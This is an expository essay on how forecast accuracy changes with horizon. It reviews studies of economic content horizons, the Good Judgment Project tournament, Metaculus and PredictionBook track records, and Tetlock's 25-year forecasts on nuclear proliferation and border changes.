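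Some variables change slowly. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects, such as national borders, where between 5% and 25% of cases change over twenty-five years, or roughly 0.2% to 1.1% a year if the risk is constant. "No change" is therefore a good forecast for any one country.

An aggregate can be predictable when its parts are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Tallinn on 15 July 2036, but that July will almost certainly be warmer than that January. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* (Galbraith and Tkacz, 2007) points out that a meteorologist asked for the temperature on a date a year away would normally give the historical average for that date. Climate scientists can forecast changes in such averages without knowing the weather on any particular day, because the averages depend on things like the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

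Averaging reduces error because independent errors tend to cancel. If n independent quantities each have a typical error of σ, their average has a typical error of σ/√n. For example, if yearly growth varies independently by 2 points around a known average, a forecast of average growth over the next decade will typically be off by only 0.6 points, but a forecast of the economy's size at the end of the decade will be off by about 6%. Averaging helps much less when one shock affects all the parts together. A life insurer can predict how many of its customers will die much better than it can predict which ones, but a pandemic can make both forecasts wrong.

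### How far ahead growth forecasts beat the average

Economists have measured how far ahead growth forecasts are useful. Galbraith calls this limit the *content horizon*, the point beyond which a forecast is no more accurate than the long-run average. His measure of a forecast's content is a skill score with that average as the baseline.

Galbraith and Tkacz estimated content horizons, meaning how far ahead a model forecasts better than simply predicting the average, for the United States and Canada. They used data from 1969 to 2004, fitting several statistical models to the earlier years and testing them on the later ones. For quarterly GDP growth, even the best model's squared error was at least 2% lower than the average's only up to two quarters ahead. With a 10% threshold, the horizon was one quarter in Canada, while in the United States no model met the threshold even one quarter ahead.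 Yet some published studies forecast American GDP as far as 40 quarters ahead.

The models did much better on other variables, still beating the average for inflation at 36 months and for the US government's budget balance at 16 quarters, the longest horizons in the study. Galbraith and Tkacz warn that these results may overstate the models' skill. If inflation moved from a high average to a low one during the period, it would spend years above its overall average and then years below it, and a model could beat that average just by projecting recent inflation forward.

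Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *The trouble with predictions*, tested professional forecasts instead of models. Their data came from Consensus Economics, a company that surveys forecasters, and covered the G7 countries from 1996 to 2016 and the euro area from 2004. Forecasts of quarterly growth were informative up to about two quarters ahead, and forecasts of annual inflation up to about three. The inflation result overstates the forecasters' skill, because an annual rate includes quarters whose prices they already know. The earlier study's horizon of 36 months was probably longer partly because it covered a different period, since inflation in rich countries was much steadier after 1996. Breitung and Knüppel acknowledge that their sample may be too small to detect a little skill at longer horizons.

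Isiklar and Lahiri used forecasts from the same company for 18 rich countries from 1989 to 2004, but for growth over a whole calendar year. They conclude that the forecasts generally have little value beyond 18 months. At 24 months, their detailed results show forecasts beating a baseline of the previous year's growth in only four countries, though their abstract says seven. Forecasts for Ireland did not beat it until ten months before the end of the year. At long horizons, this baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses a figure that forecasters don't yet have. In January 2002, for example, a forecaster predicting growth in 2003 does not know what growth in 2002 will be. When Isiklar and Lahiri instead used average growth over ten years as the baseline, the forecasts were more accurate at every horizon in most cases.

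| Study | Forecast | Baseline | How far ahead forecasts beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galbraith and Tkacz | Quarterly growth, by models | Long-run average | 0 to 2 quarters |
| Breitung and Knüppel | Quarterly growth, by professionals | Average over the period | About 2 quarters |
| Isiklar and Lahiri | Annual growth, by professionals | Last year's growth | 10 to 24 months, depending on the country |
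| Isiklar and Lahiri | Annual growth, by professionals | Ten-year average | 24 months in most cases, the longest tested |
| The Economist | Annual growth, by professionals | Last year's growth | Less than 22 months |

The estimates range from zero to at least two years because the studies use different targets and baselines. None of the studies suggests that anyone could forecast whether 2036 will be a better year than 2037. They provide much less evidence about average growth over the decade, which depends on whether the long-run average remains stable.

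### Does the butterfly effect rule out ten-year forecasts?

Radical sceptics argue that nobody can forecast society ten years ahead because small accidents can change the course of history. In 1914, for example, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped near an assassin, and within weeks much of Europe was at war. Nobody in 1904 could have foreseen that wrong turn.

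Small accidents can change who holds power, when a war starts and which company dominates an industry. But how far ahead people can forecast also depends on how fast errors grow. Meteorologists have measured this for the atmosphere, but nobody has measured a doubling time for errors in forecasts about societies. There is probably no single one, since a coup can unfold in hours and a change in the birth rate takes decades to alter the workforce.

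The argument also holds for only some variables. The people who will turn 20 in 2036 are already about ten years old, so statisticians can estimate their number quite well, with most of the error coming from migration and deaths. A wrong turn by a driver would matter to that forecast only if it led to something as large as a war. Even the weather, the usual example of the butterfly effect, has predictable seasons.

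Probabilities can still be useful when details are unpredictable. A meteorologist cannot predict which days will be wet more than a month from now, but can still say that about a third of them usually are. Similarly, a forecaster may be well calibrated about nuclear proliferation without knowing which countries will build the weapons, although calibration alone would not make the forecasts more accurate than the base rate.

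The sceptics' better answer is Taleb's point that rare extremes can do most of the harm. Suppose a type of disaster costs $1 billion in each of 99 years and $1,000 billion in the hundredth. Someone who predicts $1 billion every year will be right 99% of the time but miss 91% of the total cost. Averaging does not solve this, because one event dominates the average. A large enough shock can also overwhelm the feedback that kept a system stable, or change borders that had not moved for generations.

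Past records are little help in estimating the probability of such shocks. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the yearly risk were constant, those roughly eighty years without nuclear use would be compatible with any risk up to about 3.7% a year, at the 95% confidence level. The probability over the next ten years could then be anywhere from almost zero to about 31%. A forecaster who wants a narrower range has to rely on judgment about deterrence, accidents and leaders.

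This answer supports a narrower claim than the sceptics' original one. It gives good reason to distrust ten-year forecasts of total war deaths or of losses from financial crises, where a single event can outweigh all the others combined. It gives much less reason to distrust forecasts of how many 20-year-olds a country will have, or of which borders will move.

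## Forecasts of weeks to a few years

Most scored forecasts of political and economic events are made less than a year ahead. One large collection comes from a tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015, and another comes from public websites where anyone can enter a probability. Both include some forecasts made a year or more ahead.

### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA set up the tournament to find better ways to collect and combine probabilities from many people. It funded five university teams to forecast the same events. According to Schoemaker and Tetlock's magazine article *Superforecasting* (2016), more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project.

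*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes how the project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Each volunteer first spent about two hours on psychological and political tests and training exercises. Those who stayed for the whole year and made at least 25 forecasts were paid. The volunteers knew more about politics than the general population and scored higher on intelligence tests, so even the project's "ordinary" forecasters were unusual.

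IARPA wrote the questions. One from September 2011 asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Others asked whether China's growth would exceed a certain rate in a given quarter, or whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman, Baker and colleagues write in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that IARPA wanted a broad range of issues that matter to foreign policy and did not try to choose questions suited to statistical models. Over the four years, the project's forecasters gave probabilities for more than 500 events.

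IARPA scored the teams with a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared error for every possible answer. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance to something that happens is penalized 0.16 for "yes" and 0.16 for "no". The total of 0.32 is twice the score under the definition used here, so scores in the project's papers need to be halved before they are compared with scores from other sources.

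The Good Judgment Project won by so much that after two years IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. Part of its advantage came from how it combined forecasts. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, explain that the most successful formula took a kind of average of the forecasters' odds and then usually pushed it towards 0% or 100%. Suppose everyone gives an event a 70% chance, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the formula squares the odds, they become 49 to 9, or 84%. The reasoning is that people who reach 70% for different reasons know more between them than any one of them does. The project used data to estimate how far to push the average, and gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

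These combined forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 86% of cases, and were up to 60% more accurate than the simple average of a control group's forecasts. The 86% is less impressive than it sounds because it includes forecasts made days before the outcome, when the news had often made the answer clear.

The project also ran randomised experiments. In all four years, people who worked in online teams did better than those who worked alone. An hour of training halved overconfidence for the following year. Forecasters learned to start from how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for overconfidence and excessive caution. Moore and colleagues found that forecasters were overconfident by only about 3% overall, and by 1% if they had both training and a team.

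That is much better than the result for Tetlock's earlier experts, who were persistently overconfident. Moore and colleagues point out that those experts had no training, little practice, no reward for accuracy and no prompt feedback. Someone making ten-year forecasts today could have the training and perhaps the reward, but would still have to wait ten years for feedback.

### Whether the superforecasters' lead lasted

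At the end of each year, the project grouped the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams. Among thousands of participants, some will finish near the top by luck. If the ranking had been due only to luck, the superforecasters would have dropped back to average the following year, and only about 2% of them would have finished in the top 2% again.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the project's 2015 paper, reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on many topics. Roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. There was some movement back towards the average, as one would expect if both skill and luck affected the ranking.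 The best superforecaster in the second year, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14 on IARPA's scale, where random guessing would have scored 0.53 (about 0.07 and 0.27 when halved).

Members of the elite teams shared more news and asked each other more questions than members of other teams did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. A superforecaster's score in later years therefore reflects help from good teammates as well as personal skill. Forecasters outside the top group were also consistent. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years, and found that individual skill was "surprisingly consistent over time", which luck cannot explain.

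It is less clear what the skill consists of. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by the same researchers, reports that accurate forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds. They also spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often. Frequent revision predicted accuracy better than any other habit the project measured.

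Frequent revision improves scores partly because IARPA averaged them over every day a question was open. Suppose two people both start at 50% on a question that stays open for 120 days, and on day 60 the news makes the event almost certain. One moves to 95% that day and the other only on day 110. If the event happens, the first averages about 0.13 and the second about 0.23 (lower is better), though neither foresaw it on day one. People can therefore improve their tournament scores by following the news as well as by foresight, but only foresight is useful for a ten-year forecast that someone has to act on now.

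### Accuracy at 125 and 375 days

Comparing forecasts made the same length of time before the outcome can separate foresight from attention to the news. The project did this in its unpublished fourth-year report to IARPA, and Muehlhauser reproduced the resulting chart in his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy. The chart covers the second to fourth years of the tournament and shows accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC).

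Suppose a forecaster answers five questions. She gave 60% and 20% to the two events that happened, and 40%, 10% and 5% to the three that did not. To draw the curve, one picks a cut-off and treats every probability at or above it as a "yes":

| Cut-off | Events correctly called | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 40% | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 20% | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 10% | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
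| 5% | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The ROC curve plots the share of events correctly called against the false alarm rate. Here the area under it is 5/6, or 0.83. Pairing each event that happened with each one that did not gives the same number, because in five of the six pairs she gave the higher probability to the event that happened.

Muehlhauser describes the measure more loosely, as how often forecasters gave the answer that turned out to be correct a probability above 50% ("the right side of maybe"). This can differ a lot from AUC, because a forecaster who never goes above 50% can still have a perfect AUC.

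About 375 days before the questions closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance, while superforecasters did substantially better. Superforecasters were roughly as accurate at about 125 days as at 375. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right.

If superforecasters lost so little accuracy between four months and a year, they might keep some of it for much longer. Muehlhauser concludes that the chart is at least compatible with accuracy falling "fairly slowly" at longer horizons. The chart is one of the few pieces of evidence from the project against the radical sceptics' view.

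But the two horizons do not cover the same questions. Most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, and only questions that stayed open for more than a year could have forecasts at 375 days. The result at 375 days must therefore rest on fewer questions, and perhaps easier ones. If they were easier, superforecasters could have scored the same at both distances even though their foresight declined. Easier questions can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary forecasters were near chance at 375 days. Still, ten years is almost ten times as far ahead, and steady scores across eight months are weak evidence of how well superforecasters would do at that distance.

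Friedman and colleagues found some indirect evidence of skill at the project's longer horizons. They rounded 888,328 forecasts to coarser categories, such as the seven that American intelligence analysts use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the short-range forecasts did not account for the loss. If the finer differences between probabilities had been noise at longer horizons, rounding would not have reduced accuracy there.

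Forecasters also remained well calibrated. Moore and colleagues found that they became more accurate as information came in, and that their confidence rose at about the same rate.

### Metaculus and PredictionBook

Forecasts on the public forecasting sites reach further ahead than those in the tournament did, but the data are messier. PredictionBook opened in 2008 and Metaculus in 2015, and hobbyists make most of the forecasts on both. Metaculus moderators resolve each question using written criteria, whereas anyone can write or judge a question on PredictionBook. For example, one PredictionBook entry predicted that someone called Matt would be happy that nobody could instantly "Rick roll" him any more (trick him into opening a Rick Astley video).

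In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav collected about 48,000 forecasts on 557 Metaculus questions and 44,000 on 13,356 PredictionBook questions. Metaculus did not publish individual forecasts, so its figures are snapshots of the *community prediction*, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The longest horizon was just under four years on Metaculus and just over ten years on PredictionBook. But half of the forecasts on each site had horizons of about four months or less, and fewer than a quarter had horizons of more than a year.

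When niplav pooled all the forecasts, horizon hardly seemed to matter. The correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus, where more distant forecasts were very slightly worse, and −0.02 on PredictionBook, where they were very slightly better. Niplav then gave each question a single score and compared it with how long the question had stayed open. Questions that stayed open longer scored slightly better on PredictionBook, with a correlation of −0.05. The correlation on Metaculus was −0.01, which could easily have arisen by chance. A larger set of 1,374 Metaculus questions that had resolved by March 2023 also shows no relationship, with a correlation of 0.01.

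Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extended this work with 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts by 1,846 people. He sorted them by horizon and also calculated the score that the same probabilities would have earned if they had been perfectly calibrated:

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
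| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

On these figures, people predicted events more than five years away better than events less than a year away. Nearly all of the improvement came from forecasters giving more extreme probabilities on the long-range questions, probably because those questions looked easier. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters get lower Brier scores when they give more extreme probabilities. Between the shortest and longest horizons, the actual score fell by 0.022 and the perfectly calibrated score (fourth column) fell by 0.020.

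On both sites, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap grew with the horizon. Dillon fitted a simple correction to half of the PredictionBook data, using only people with at least 25 forecasts. The correction lowers a 70% forecast to 64% at horizons under a year and to 49% at horizons over five years. He warns against treating these figures as exact adjustments, because the corrected long-range forecasts were still not well calibrated on the other half of the data.

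Dillon thinks that people partly neglected base rates. Most questions asked whether some particular thing would happen, and with years to go, almost any plausible story can seem to deserve more than 10%. Forecasts near 50% were no more common at long horizons, which counts against another explanation he considered, that people fell back on 50% when a question was distant. The bias towards "yes" may also affect forecasts of dramatic events ten years away, although the evidence for it comes from hobbyists, most of whom had no formal training.

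A few people also made most of the forecasts in the PredictionBook data, with 76 users making 68% of them and one of those users making 4,301. Those 76 averaged a score of 0.153, while the 615 people who made a single forecast averaged 0.245. The people in the second group would have done slightly better by always answering 41%, the rate at which events happened on questions answered by the least active users. Dillon found no clear sign that the frequent forecasters had improved with practice. Their first 50 forecasts scored 0.153 and their last 50 scored 0.156, though other people also did worse on the later questions, which suggests that those questions were harder.

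For Metaculus, Dillon used 798 questions. The community prediction scored 0.151 at horizons under a year, 0.167 at one to two years and 0.169 beyond two years, so accuracy fell a little with distance. (On AI questions, Metaculus reports that its forecasts beat naive baselines.)

Whether the longer forecasts showed any skill depends on how often the events happened. By late 2019, about 29% of Metaculus questions had resolved "yes". Someone who always said 29% would have scored 0.206 on a set with that base rate. The community prediction's error would have been about 27% lower than that at under a year and 18% lower beyond two years. But if only 20% of the events on the longer questions happened, always saying 20% would have scored 0.160, better than the community prediction's 0.169. We can't tell from Dillon's averages alone which base rate is closer to the truth.

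### Why questions with longer lifetimes can score better

Forecasts get worse the further ahead they are made, yet forecasts on longer questions score as well as those on shorter ones, or better. Two invented questions show how these findings can both be true. One asks whether a parliament will pass a disputed bill within two months, and it does. The other asks whether a certain country will leave the European Union within five years, and it does not.

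| Question | Time before the outcome | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed bill | 60 days | 50% | 0.250 |
| Disputed bill | 30 days | 65% | 0.123 |
| Disputed bill | 1 day | 80% | 0.040 |
| Leaving the EU | 5 years | 8% | 0.006 |
| Leaving the EU | 2 years | 5% | 0.003 |
| Leaving the EU | 30 days | 1% | 0.0001 |

On each question, the earlier forecasts score worse than the later ones. Yet the five-year forecast about the EU scores better than the forecast about the bill made the day before the vote. On a single graph of all six forecasts, accuracy seems to improve as the time between forecast and outcome increases. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined.

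Differences in base rates produce the same effect over many questions. Suppose forecasters have a Brier score of 0.17 on disputed bills, half of which pass, and 0.085 on five-year questions about dramatic changes, a tenth of which resolve "yes". Their Brier score is twice as good on the five-year questions, but their skill score against the base rate is 6%, compared with 32% on the bills.

People's choice of questions makes this more likely. Niplav suggests that people like to ask long-range questions about subjects such as population or the climate, which researchers have modelled more thoroughly than elections or markets. Users of these sites can also skip questions they know nothing about.

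The age of a site also distorts the sample. If Metaculus opened a question in 2016 about whether something would happen by 2040, the question could resolve by 2021 only if the event had already happened, because it can't resolve as "no" before the deadline. The long questions that have resolved early are therefore disproportionately ones where the answer was "yes". This can't explain Dillon's finding that events happened less often than people expected, because it makes events look more common than they are. It may have hidden some of the bias.

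Comparing forecasts on the same question avoids most of these problems. Niplav did this by fitting a line to the Brier scores of the forecasts on each question and averaging the slopes, leaving out PredictionBook questions with fewer than ten forecasts. Earlier forecasts were worse on both sites. Each extra day between the forecast and the question's resolution added about 0.003 to the Brier score on Metaculus and 0.0025 on PredictionBook, or between 0.07 and 0.09 for every 30 days.

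The direction of that result is more trustworthy than its size. A forecast no better than a coin toss scores 0.25, but these lines would pass 0.25 after about three months and exceed 1, the worst possible score, in just over a year. The slopes mainly reflect how quickly forecasts improve in the last weeks before an answer, when the news often reveals it. They contain almost no information about whether a forecast made ten years ahead is worse than one five years ahead.

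Niplav also tried to estimate the distance at which forecasts become no better than guessing, by fitting curves on which the Brier score rises to 0.25. One type of curve gave 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook, while another gave 75 days and less than a day. Niplav tells readers not to put much faith in these numbers. One problem is the assumption that scores end up at 0.25. If 20% of events happen, a forecaster who always says 20% scores 0.16 at any distance, so forecasters could lose all skill without their scores getting close to 0.25.

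### How little data there are beyond two years

In 2023, anyone scoring forecasts made five years before a question resolved had only eight Metaculus questions to use. If penalties typically vary by 0.2 from one question to the next, an average over eight questions has a margin of error of about 0.14. That is too wide to distinguish a respectable true average penalty of 0.15 from the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%.

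Few long-range forecasts could be scored, mostly because not enough time had passed. In March 2023, the average question on Metaculus was due to resolve almost 28 years after publication, so the site already had many long-range forecasts awaiting an outcome. It has since grown to about 22,000 questions and more than 3.2 million predictions, according to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. But even its oldest questions could not reach a ten-year horizon before 2025, and they are few compared with those added since.

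PredictionBook has 1,369 forecasts that look more than five years ahead, but they provide far fewer independent tests, partly because several people often answered the same question. Dillon also expected the pandemic to have affected many predictions made in 2015, whatever their subject.

Prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, provide little reliable evidence on longer-range forecasts. Dillon looked at several and found that only PredictIt had many long-running questions. Most of those were about whether a particular politician would run for president in a particular year, and he considered the prices unreliable because many of the probabilities were very low.

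Long horizons distort such prices because traders have to tie up their money. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening within five years. A contract that pays $1 if it does *not* happen should be worth about 98 cents. But if traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the market pays no interest, they will offer only about 81 cents. The opposite contract can then stay as high as 19 cents because no one would make money by correcting the price. That price looks like a 19% chance. The distortion would be larger over ten years.

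A cleaner test would have the same people forecast the same quantity over several time spans. Metaculus began one in 2022, when it asked forecasters to predict measures of human progress for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. The first scores for its ten-year forecasts will come in 2032. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, included both near-term and long-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025.

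## Political forecasts checked after five, ten and twenty-five years

Tetlock's earlier project, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), covered events much further ahead than the IARPA tournament did. Its forecasts ranged from one to twenty-five years ahead, but Tetlock could score few beyond five years in the book. In 2022 he and his colleagues returned to two sets of twenty-five-year forecasts, which they could by then check.

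### What the 2005 book measured

According to Muehlhauser, each participant answered questions about four countries, two inside their own field and two outside it, on an average of seventeen topics, such as election results, coups, tax rates, economic growth and defence spending. Each topic usually had three possible outcomes. For example, the largest party in a parliament could lose that position, keep it or strengthen it. Participants rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10. Participants typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, according to the online summary *Expert Political judgment*. The "non-experts" in the results below are the same specialists answering questions outside their own field.

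The experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, though they beat undergraduates at Berkeley. Knowing more about a country made little difference to accuracy, but "hedgehogs", who explained events with one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who combined many smaller ones. When an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

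Tetlock compared short-term forecasts (one to two years) with long-term ones (mostly three to five years, plus a few longer ones that had come due). The typical gap and the share of variation in this table use his own conversions:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Discrimination | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
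| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 15 points | 0.027 | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.021 | 13% |

These are the numbers behind the 2015 claim that experts' accuracy declined "toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser had expected a larger decline when he first heard the claim. The experts' discrimination fell by about a fifth, while the non-experts' fell by less than a tenth and their calibration improved.

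The claim is fairer as a description of the experts' overall accuracy. Forecasters beat the base rate on the Brier score only if their discrimination, or ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, is larger than their calibration error. If Tetlock's two measures combine in the usual way, the experts managed this at short range (0.027 against 0.023) but not at long range (0.021 against 0.026). Even so, their discrimination at long range was more than three-quarters of what it was at short range. With better calibration, which training can provide, they would have beaten the base rate at both ranges.

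The scores are also weak evidence about forecasts ten years ahead, because the result depends on how one extrapolates from them. Assuming typical horizons of 1.5 years for short-term forecasts and 4 years for long-term ones, the experts' discrimination would reach zero about thirteen years ahead if it kept falling by the same amount each year. If it instead kept falling by the same proportion each year, they would still have more than half of their long-term discrimination at ten years.

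Popular accounts claimed more than the data supported. Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible* quotes a *Foreign Policy* article, co-written by Tetlock, which said that most experts predicting five years ahead do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps". In the 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues write more cautiously that the 2005 project did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, and that it "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy".

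### The forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Few people expected to find any skill twenty-five years ahead, so Tetlock asked for such forecasts only when he had the chance. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of whom counted as proliferation experts. Another round in 1997 had 34 participants, including eleven proliferation experts and nine experts on borders, with some people counted as both. The rest were well-educated generalists, who are harder for experts to beat than the general public.

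Both rounds included the proliferation questions, but only the 1997 round included questions about borders. Forecasters gave the probability that a secessionist movement would take territory from a country and win recognition from at least one other state, or that a boundary between two states would change through force or negotiation. The 40 questions covered possible secessions from countries such as Canada, Spain and Sudan, and boundary disputes such as those between Russia and Estonia or China and India.

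Tetlock and colleagues judged that nine of the 40 changes had happened by 2022. These nine are not independent, because three involve Ethiopia, two involve Russia and two involve Serbia. Some of the judgments are debatable. For example, the nine include a secession from Ethiopia, although Eritrea had become independent in 1993, four years before the first of these forecasts. When the researchers reversed their verdict on the separate question about the Ethiopia–Eritrea border, the scores hardly changed.

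### Accuracy at each horizon

These are the average Brier scores (lower is better), beside those of the "no change" rule and the base-rate rule:

| Subject | Horizon | Events that happened | "No change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation | 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation | 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
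| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The proliferation experts' error was two and a half times as large at twenty-five years as at five. But the error of the base-rate rule grew about four and a half times. Skill scores with that rule as the baseline correct for this:

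| Forecasters | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Proliferation non-experts | −0.29 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The five-year proliferation figures are very weak evidence about the experts' skill, because only one event happened within five years and the published scores are rounded. A published score of 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so the experts' true skill score could be anywhere between −0.08 and 0.35. At ten and twenty-five years, rounding changes the figures by at most about 0.06.

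Base rates therefore explain some but not all of the rise in error. Between ten and twenty-five years, the proliferation experts lost about a fifth of their skill, and the forecasters of border changes lost more than half. At twenty-five years, the border forecasters' error was only 14% lower than that of someone who knew in advance how many of the changes would happen, but a third lower than that of the "no change" rule, which needs no hindsight.

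*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three published commentaries, reports a similar pattern using AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On proliferation, AUC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five for experts, and from 0.93 to 0.89 for non-experts. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

In one of the commentaries, *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, the political scientist Paul Poast finds it encouraging that the forecasters classified over 90% of cases correctly, meaning that their probabilities were on the right side of 50%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always saying "no" would have been right about 92% of the time on proliferation, where the forecasters were right 94% to 96% of the time, and 85% on borders, where they were right about 90% of the time.

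The value of expertise is easier to see in forecasts that gave an event more than a 50% chance. On proliferation, experts were wrong in 23% of these forecasts (15 of 66) and non-experts in 45% (37 of 83). On borders, expertise hardly helped, as experts were wrong in 24% and non-experts in 27%.

Forecasters underestimated border changes, especially the later ones. The non-experts gave an average probability of 46% to the five changes that happened within ten years, and 41% to all nine that happened within twenty-five years. Since a cumulative probability cannot fall as the horizon lengthens, their average for the four later changes must have been about 35% or less. Those four happened more than a decade after the forecasts, in the period when South Sudan became independent (2011) and Russia seized Crimea (2014).

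### Which countries the experts suspected

The averages for individual countries show where the proliferation experts gained their advantage. These are the probabilities for twenty-five years, with both rounds combined:

| Country | Declared and tested nuclear weapons by the deadline? | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
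| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |
| South Korea | No | 5% | 10% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

Non-experts identified the right group of countries (India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iraq and Iran) but gave them all almost the same probability. Experts gave higher probabilities to the three that went on to test nuclear weapons than to Iraq, but the gap was smaller for Iran, which was their biggest mistake.

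In 1997, one participant explained that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The participant thought India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea tested a weapon nine years later. The participant found the Middle East harder to judge, because several states had the means but Israel and the United States were watching them. Based on the pattern of forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues think that most of the experts reasoned this way and that outsiders did not.

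Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, suggests why the generalists did worse. As Tetlock and colleagues summarise her argument in their reply, she thinks they reasoned as many scholars of world politics did at the time. On this view, states have to protect themselves because no higher authority will, so any state with dangerous neighbours and enough technology will sooner or later want the bomb. That reasoning makes Japan, South Korea and Taiwan look likely to seek it, but leaves out domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of attack, all of which can stop a weapons programme. The averages mostly fit her explanation, since the generalists gave higher probabilities than the experts to most of the countries that this theory singles out. But they gave slightly lower probabilities to Germany and Iran, and the differences elsewhere were often only a few points.

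Sceptics can object that the experts gained their lead on easy questions, since any attentive newspaper reader could rule out Sweden or Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts still lead on hard cases alone. But one of their definitions of "hard" includes only the three countries that acquired weapons, which is a poor test because anyone who gave every country a high probability would do well on it.

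A fairer test includes the countries that looked dangerous but did not acquire weapons. For the five main suspects, counting each country once, the published averages and spread of forecasts give estimated Brier scores of about 0.19 for experts and 0.28 for non-experts. Since three of the five acquired weapons, always saying 60% would have scored 0.24. Only the experts beat that rule, so easy questions cannot explain the whole difference. Five countries are still very few, and, as Tetlock and colleagues accept, the experts would have lost their advantage if every question had been as hard as the one about Iran.

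### Averaging the forecasts

Tetlock and colleagues also tested whether a group's average forecast was more accurate than its members' own forecasts. They drew 500 random groups of each size and scored each group's average forecast. In large enough groups, the average beat both the typical individual and the base-rate rule at every horizon and on both subjects.

An average is bound to do at least as well as its typical member on the Brier score, because

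score of the average forecast = average of the individual scores − variance of the forecasts

The experts' forecasts for North Korea averaged 72%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Their individual scores therefore averaged about 0.14, while the average forecast scored about 0.08. Averaging helps more when forecasters disagree more, which helps explain why it improved the twenty-five-year forecasts most, since forecasts varied more at that horizon. Beating the base-rate rule is more informative than this improvement, because averaging does not guarantee it.

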